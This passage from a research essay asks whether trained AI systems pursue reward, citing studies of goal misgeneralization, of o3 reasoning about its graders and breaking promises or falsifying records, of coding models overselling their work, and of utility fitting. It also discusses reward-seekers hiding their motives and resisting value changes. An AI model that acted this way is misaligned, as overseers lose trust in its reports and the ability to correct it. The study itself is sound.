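The reward multiplies the change to θ, but the robot never receives it as an input, because its only input is the forecast. No part of the robot predicts a reward, and it would behave the same if the engineer stopped giving points after training. Developers train language models with more elaborate methods, but the reward still acts by changing the parameters.

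A system can still learn about its reward in other ways. A game might show the score on the screen, and a language model may have read thousands of pages about how developers train language models.

### Two early arguments

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave alignment researchers terms for the difference between the training objective and a learned one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), before there was much evidence about what trained systems pursue. They call the learning algorithm a base optimizer, because it searches for parameters that score well. Training might produce a network that itself searches through possible plans for one that scores well on some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of giving it the right objective "inner alignment". They also warn that a system isn't an optimizer just because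 its behavior maximizes something. The trained robot, for example, comes close to maximizing expected reward but doesn't search through plans.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents that mainly value reward. He also argued that reward isn't a kind of utility function, because it works by strengthening some ways of thinking and acting.

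In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to pick up the trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button itself, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about the button. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead.

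In reply to the point that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object in a maze is the only red one, an agent that heads for red things gets as much reward as an agent that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't have that as their main goal.

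The second claim seems overstated. In the umbrella calculation, the average update to θ depends on the difference between the two actions' expected rewards. An engineer who chooses the points is therefore rating outcomes and deciding where training leads, although the robot doesn't have to contain those ratings.

Turner acknowledged limits to his first claim. In 2023 he restricted the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He had also not yet analyzed language models trained first on text and then with reinforcement learning. He allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since such thoughts would be useful in every task. Today's language models are trained in both of these ways. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, argues that the claim fails even within Turner's restriction, because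 training can produce a network that runs its own learning algorithm.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on learned goals supports Turner's point about things that accompany reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

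*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. This small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than from having partly learned the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, a critic that estimated how much reward was to come and an actor that chose the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and showing the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall at the end passable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, away from the place the critic rated highest.

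| Meaning of "objective" | In CoinRun |
| --- | --- |
| Designers' aim | get the coin |
| Training reward | 10 for the coin, 0 otherwise |
| Learned objective | unclear, since the critic favors the wall and the actor runs past it |
| Fitted utility function | higher the further right the agent gets |

More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

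An agent can learn to pursue a stand-in for the reward even if the two don't match perfectly in training. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

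These experiments show that an agent can get a high reward in training without learning to pursue what was rewarded. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that the agent learned to search through plans. The experiments are also weak evidence on whether a system could come to pursue reward itself, since a small network that sees only a game's pixels has little chance to learn that anyone is training it.

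### Language models that reason about their graders

Some language models now reason about their training without being prompted to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. It became more common on both alignment tests and engineering tasks as training went on. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

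It is less clear how this reasoning affected what o3 did. In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more common or stayed about as common, but successful reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task) stayed very rare in training. A model might not act on its written thoughts about the grader, and it might also act on thoughts it never writes down.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior. They trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), each on a different large set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a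 supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what someone else wants, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that its developers want the same thing, and act on that. The late checkpoint usually did what the grader rewarded, even when this meant keeping its promise against the leadership's wishes. It also showed a much larger gap in a second test, in which the model could falsify records.

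The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose across four checkpoints, though the rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. In one style of code, its average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

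This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model follow what it believes its grader rewards. It comes mainly from one training run and short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to please a known party. It mostly worked, but a model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

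Højmark and colleagues report, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, that steering against the model's internal representation of graders changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model uses the representation, but not that approval is its goal, because an agent with a different goal could also use information about graders.

### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

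The blogger Nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Many users complain that coding models oversell their work. The models keep doing it after a user objects, even when they acknowledge that the user dislikes it. A system trying to please the user, or to fool a judge into thinking the user was pleased, should stop. The overselling looks more like a reflex that earned reward in training and now serves no purpose.

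One of the metagaming researchers replied in the comments that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cited the experiment with invented documents. Nostalgebraist accepted this but said that the behavior people see depends on the setting. These views are compatible, since a model might pursue a grader's approval on tasks that look like training exercises and act out of habit elsewhere. *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning puts no pressure on a model to be consistent across settings, except where consistency is useful. If so, a trained model may not have a single goal.

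Training can also have effects that fit neither description. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom recount a 2025 Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks later behaved badly in unrelated situations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no such behavior.

### Why reward-seeking might grow

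There is a good argument that more capable systems will increasingly pursue reward. An agent that learns to run right does well only in games where the coin is on the right, whereas one that works out what the grader will reward can do well on almost any task. Training on many different tasks should therefore favor the second strategy, once a model knows enough to use it.

Reward seeking may also be hard to train away. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated the two goals and lowered the reward of an agent with the wrong one. Developers can't do the same to an agent that correctly predicts the grader, because it gets a high reward wherever they put the coin. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 post by the team that ran the experiment with invented documents, adds that whenever a model correctly sees a conflict between what is rewarded and what its developers intend, training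 strengthens its tendency to choose the reward.

Turner was right that reward works by changing the system, and that high reward in training doesn't show that a system values reward. But he wrote that he saw no strong reason to focus on agents that optimize reward, and the o3 results provide one. By his definition, such an agent will sacrifice completing a task to get reward. The late checkpoint did something close to this when it kept its promise because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

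The results also support Hubinger and colleagues' distinction between a training reward and a model's learned objective, though they don't show that o3 contains a single stored objective. Even when a model cares about approval, that learned objective is distinct from the reward used to train it. Højmark and colleagues tested their models after fine-tuning, when rewards no longer changed the models' parameters, and the models still acted on what they believed a grader would reward.

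### Observations that would separate the explanations

A system might seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values. *11 open empirical problems* considers current models more likely to seek it for its own sake, but says that the results fit both explanations. To distinguish them, it proposes changing whether a model believes that graders have any power over its long-term goals. The table compares this test with two others.

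| What drives the behavior | Grader and developers disagree | The usual behavior stops earning approval or helping anyone | Graders lose power over the system's future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developers' aim | follows the developers | drops the behavior | no change |
| A habit from training | keeps the habit | keeps the behavior | no change |
| Approval for its own sake | follows the grader | drops the behavior | no change |
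| Approval as a means | follows the grader | drops the behavior | stops following the grader |

According to *are ais more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a reward-seeking system has a reason to hide its motive in order to stay in use if it cares about reward in later tasks, but not if it cares only about reward in its current task. Researchers could look for concealment in cases where discovery would reduce only later reward.

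Telling a model what the grader wants may not be a good test of the model's goals, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues put a conflict between the grader and the user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 reasoned that this was a test and wrote the code in the user's style. This result doesn't show whether the model cared about the user or wanted to please whoever was grading the test, since either goal would have led to the same code.

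## Measuring utility functions in language models

An observer who doesn't know how developers trained a language model can still study its goals by asking it to choose between outcomes and fitting a utility function to its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 models and concluded that value systems have already emerged in AI systems. Several groups have since tested whether such utility functions predict what models do in other situations.

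### From answers to numbers

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones with this procedure:

1. Show the model two outcomes, labeled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
2. Repeat the question, usually ten times, and also ask it with the outcomes in the opposite order.
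3. Count how often the model picked each outcome, whichever letter the outcome had.
4. Fit a utility to every outcome, then use the fit to choose more pairs. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar utilities and on outcomes they had seldom asked about.
5. Check whether the utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit.

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome o as a number that varies randomly each time the question comes up:

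U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o)).

The average, μ(o), is what researchers report as the outcome's utility, and σ(o) measures how much the number varies. On each occasion the language model picks whichever outcome has the larger number. The probability that it picks x over y is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

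*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version of the method and sets every σ to 1. A model's utilities for x and y then differ by 1 if it picks x over y 76 percent of the time, and by 2 if it picks x 92 percent of the time.

### Why gambles need a separate test

The spacing of these utilities comes from how consistently the model answers, whereas the spacing of vNM utilities comes from preferences over gambles, so the two can differ.

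Suppose a language model, asked about the walker's outcomes, picks staying dry without an umbrella over staying dry with one 76 percent of the time, and staying dry with one over getting wet 92 percent of the time. With every σ set to 1, the three utilities are 3, 2 and 0, which puts staying dry with the umbrella at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model might still be indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst. The vNM utility of staying dry with the umbrella would then be 0.8.

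A model that gave the same answer to each question every time would cause a different problem, because its answers would show the order of the outcomes but not how far apart their utilities are.

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. They also used lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. Its utility should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

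For both kinds of lottery, the average error fell as models became more capable. This is evidence that, in the stronger models, the utility scale estimated from noisy answers also works approximately for lotteries. But a low average error doesn't rule out particular violations of the axioms, such as the Allais choices.

### What the first study found

Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles like the fruit trader's among randomly chosen triples of outcomes. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent for choices made by coin toss. Larger models also favored one outcome over another more decisively, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better.

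The researchers treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but forced choices can't show whether a model's preferences have gaps. A model that picks each of two outcomes half the time might be indifferent between them or might have a gap like the collector's.

The letters labeling the options also influence the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often picked "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which improved predictions of other choices. But averaging can hide a weak preference, because a model that slightly prefers x but always answers "A" will look exactly indifferent.

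Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, propose conditions for interpreting a model's answer probabilities as stable preferences. One condition is that the model should be equally likely to choose either of two labels for the same option. A researcher can check this by offering the same outcome as both A and B.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the rankings aren't just a product of the A-or-B format. But the answers are still statements about what the model would choose, so they don't show that the ranking guides its other behavior.

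To compare how a model values lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utilities of saving N lives in each country, then looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly. Stretching the utility scale wouldn't change this exchange rate, because outcomes with equal utility would still have equal utility, but the rate does depend on how well the curves fit.

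### Looking inside and changing the answers

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the network contains the information, but a model can represent how good an outcome sounds without using that representation to decide what to do.

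Changing the model provides better evidence of whether its forced-choice and open-ended answers are connected. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same forced-choice answers as a simulated assembly of American citizens. On questions outside the training set, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. When answering open-ended questions, it gave its highest-utility answer 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6 percent before the training. This suggests some connection, though a weak one in a model of this size.

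In their conclusion, Mazeika and colleagues describe "the emergence of genuine internal utilities". This is a mentalist claim, but most of their evidence would fit an as-if reading equally well. The trend with scale is also hard to interpret. They measure capability by scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and a small model may look incoherent because it doesn't understand the questions. The strongest models they tested date from 2024.

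### Intransitivity without cycles

A model's choices can be free of cycles and still not fit a single noisy ranking. Suppose a model picks x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time, but x over z only 60 percent of the time. These choices contain no cycle, since the model usually picks x over both y and z. But if every choice were based on a draw from the same noisy utilities, x would rank above y and y above z in at least 80 percent of draws, so the model would pick x over z at least 80 percent of the time.

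*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) estimates how much intransitivity could arise by chance under any random utility model, which gives each option a fixed score and adds random noise. Choices were more intransitive than this for every combination of language model and dataset (p < 0.01). The paper proposes that several underlying rankings predict the choices better than one does. A fitted Thurstonian model can therefore predict most of a language model's choices and still be wrong about how it makes them.

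Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for reversals by making outcomes gradually better. They took outcomes from the first study and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write weaker and stronger versions of each, forming a ladder that might run from a small fall in global poverty to a large one. After checks by people and another language model, they kept 100 seven-step ladders.

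They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times. If a model prefers a fall in poverty to receiving a horse, it should also prefer a larger fall to the horse. For each ladder and statement, they checked whether the model's rate of choosing the ladder outcome ever dropped as the outcome improved. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of these seven-step sequences had no drop. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for a model that had only its initial training on text to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

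When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. A model might therefore choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the horse, and the horse over step 5, which is a cycle.

This conflicts less with the 1 percent figure than it seems to. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid strikes are often easy to rank, while neighboring steps on a ladder are close together. A sequence also fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If steps failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 8 percent of them went the wrong way.

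Chance could also cause some of the drops. If a model's true rates on two neighboring steps were 50 and 55 percent, and the 20 answers at each step were independent, the observed rate would fall about three times in ten. Chance probably matters less here, because the researchers used a setting that makes repeated answers vary little, and they report that models usually strongly favored one option.

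Letting models reason before they answered usually reduced the number of reversals.

| Model | Sequences with no drop, reasoning off | Sequences with no drop, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0 percent, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

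A high score isn't always a sign of well-ordered values, because a flat sequence also passes. A model that picks the horse at every step never shows a drop, even if its choices don't depend on how far poverty falls. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat sequences, and a statistical test for trends found that its choices followed the steps of the ladder less often than most models' did. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of sequences with a clear trend but increased the share without drops. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices rather than greater sensitivity to what makes an outcome better.

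Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89 percent of sequences about life and species had no drop, compared with 39 percent of those about personal freedom. A single coherence score for a model does not show these differences.

### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas: policies, and lives saved across nationalities, religions and animal species. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent in every case.

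The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two entries per task, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

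If the rankings worked as incentives, entries written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. Excluding ties, they won 51.2 percent of 8,400 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. No model showed a clear effect on any task.

The same tasks and judges did detect other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | Share won by the first |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
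| Direct request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

A request for more effort made a large difference. It should have made none if the models were already doing their best for either outcome, as one might expect of a utility maximizer with no reason to save effort. Zhou and Ackerman also found that offering a preferred outcome was no better than offering nothing, which weakens the objection that saving lives in one country or another may differ too little in value to affect the work.

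A model's beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that doubts the sponsor exists, or thinks extra effort won't help it win, has no reason to work harder, even for an outcome it values. The sponsor did have some effect, since the models did worse work for harmful causes. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the drop in quality could be a reaction to the harmful text rather than a judgment about the consequences.

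The experiment shows that a ranking can predict a model's forced choices very well without affecting the quality of its writing, but the ranking may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Costs inferred from medical decisions

Researchers can ask a model to make decisions instead of asking what it prefers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients in four diagnostic tasks, including diabetes and heart disease. The model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it for the probability that the patient was ill. They needed that probability because a model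 that defers might be unsure of the diagnosis or might weigh mistakes heavily.

Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4, and deferring a loss of 0.5. If p is the probability of illness, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to rule the illness out when p is below 12.5 percent, diagnose it when p is above 50 percent, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the losses from decisions and probabilities by assuming noisy rationality, so only the ratios between the losses are meaningful.

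They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decision was the best one under the costs it reported and under the costs fitted to its decisions. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with probability in the prompt |
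| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers derived them from the decisions they are meant to match. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Even so, the low scores for reported costs show that a model's stated priorities can be a poor description of how it decides.

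The researchers then stated the costs in the prompt and told the models to use them. If the models had followed the instruction exactly, the costs fitted to their new decisions would have matched the stated ones. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved in the wrong direction most often for DeepSeek R1, and did so in 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

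Giving a model more accurate probabilities tests whether its beliefs and utilities are separate. If they are, its decisions should improve by a predictable amount while its costs stay the same. Yamin and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.26) between the predicted and actual improvements. The models also deferred less, as though the cost of deferring had risen. This happened even when the prompt only repeated a model's own probability, which should have added no information. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, but the refitted costs describe the model only under the new prompt.

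### The Preference-Behavior Model

Inferring utilities is harder when an agent has to plan ahead or respond to someone else. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) developed the Preference-Behavior Model, which jointly estimates an agent's utilities and its departures from maximizing them.

The utility function covers the agent's own money X, its partner's money Y and an environmental outcome E:

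U = (m[(1 − k)X + kY] − q|X − Y| + vE) / 10.

The weights m, q and v give the importance of money, equality and the environment, and k is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The absolute values of m, q and v must add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

Five other numbers describe how the agent chooses:

- β measures how reliably it picks actions with higher expected utility.
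- δ measures how much weight it gives to later rounds.
- ω is the probability that it considers only the current round.
- b measures its tendency to repeat its previous action, or to avoid it if b is negative.
- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which it picks any action at random.

Let Q(a) be the expected utility of action a, and let R(a) be 1 if a repeats the previous action and 0 otherwise. When the agent plans ahead, it picks a with a probability F(a) proportional to exp(βQ(a) + bR(a)). When it looks only at the current round, it picks a with a probability S(a), which has the same form but counts only immediate effects. With n actions available, the overall probability is

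P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)F(a) + ωS(a)] + ε/n.

A game about contributing to a common fund shows why the method estimates everything together. Suppose each token an agent contributes returns 0.6 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing a token costs the agent a net 0.4, so if it cares only about money, it should contribute in the last round only when k is above 1/3. In the round before that, if the partner copies the agent's last move, each token also brings the agent 0.8 in the next round. Even a selfish agent should then contribute if it plans ahead and δ is above 0.5. An observer who assumed that the agent doesn't plan would wrongly conclude that it is altruistic.

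Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because one can't separate preferences from errors using behavior alone. Abels and colleagues separate them by assuming a particular form for each, and they acknowledge that other ways of separating them might also fit. Their assumptions do improve predictions of unseen choices, which got worse when they removed the errors and assumed nearly perfect planning.

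### From questionnaires to games, and from game to game

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 kinds of preference question, ten established and five newly designed. They also tested the models in three games: the common-fund game, a game about preventing a collective loss, and a game about sharing a resource that could run out. The games lasted up to five rounds, and the prompt specified exactly how the model's partner would behave.

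When all three models answered the preference questions without instructions about what to value, they weighted their own money and others' about equally. In the games, k was close to zero, and the models also gave less weight to the environment. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because even in the final round, with nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted.

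The researchers then gave the models instructions describing 23 different sets of priorities. Estimates from the games broadly matched the instructions, but more closely in some games than in others. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-loss game and 0.423 in the shared-resource game.

Estimates from one game predicted choices in another fairly well. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark, an ideal agent that had the instructed preferences and planned almost perfectly. They were always more accurate than the benchmark when the new game was the collective-loss game. They were slightly less accurate than the benchmark for Qwen in the shared-resource game, and for Muse when the researchers used the shared-resource game to predict the common-fund game. Predictions of the overall balance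 of money and environmental effects were less consistent.

This is better evidence of stable preferences than a high score on held-out forced choices, because the incentives changed. But the researchers measured this transfer in models they had told what to prioritize, so the stability may come partly from having the same instructions in both games. The study used one wording for each set of instructions and each game, and tested only models with about 30 billion parameters, so it can't show how much the results depend on wording or model size.

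### What the fitted utilities describe

If a model had one set of values that guided everything it did, its rankings should predict its behavior in other tasks. Results from the essay competition and the games are evidence against this. But the rankings may be inaccurate because models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The ladder experiment gives this explanation some support, since reasoning usually reduced reversals. Repeating the essay competition with rankings based on reasoned answers would test this explanation.

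The opposite view is that the rankings reflect only a stable way of answering forced-choice questions. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different labels and phrasing, and after long stretches of unrelated software text. This shows that the rankings don't depend on one particular prompt, but every version was a forced choice, so the finding doesn't favor either view. The open-ended answers and the work on donations and refusals suggest that the rankings have some influence beyond forced-choice questions.

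The remaining possibility, that models have preferences that operate only in some settings, fits the results best. It explains why a model can divide money evenly when answering a questionnaire and keep it in a game. But researchers could also use it to excuse any failed prediction, just as they can make expected utility fit any choice by redescribing the outcomes. To avoid this, they need to say in advance which settings should produce the same preferences. Predicting a model's choices in one game from its choices in another is a first step.

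A model's measured utilities depend partly on the role its prompt assigns. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks to a model's ordinary assistant and to six other characters, including an evil one and a slacker. The correlations between the seven sets of utilities were mostly weak and never above 0.51. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, and found that its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A researcher who reports a model's utilities therefore has to say which prompt produced them.

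Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which one of their preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. They say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values. To test that, researchers would have to give a model a chance to prevent such a change and see whether it did so under different prompts.
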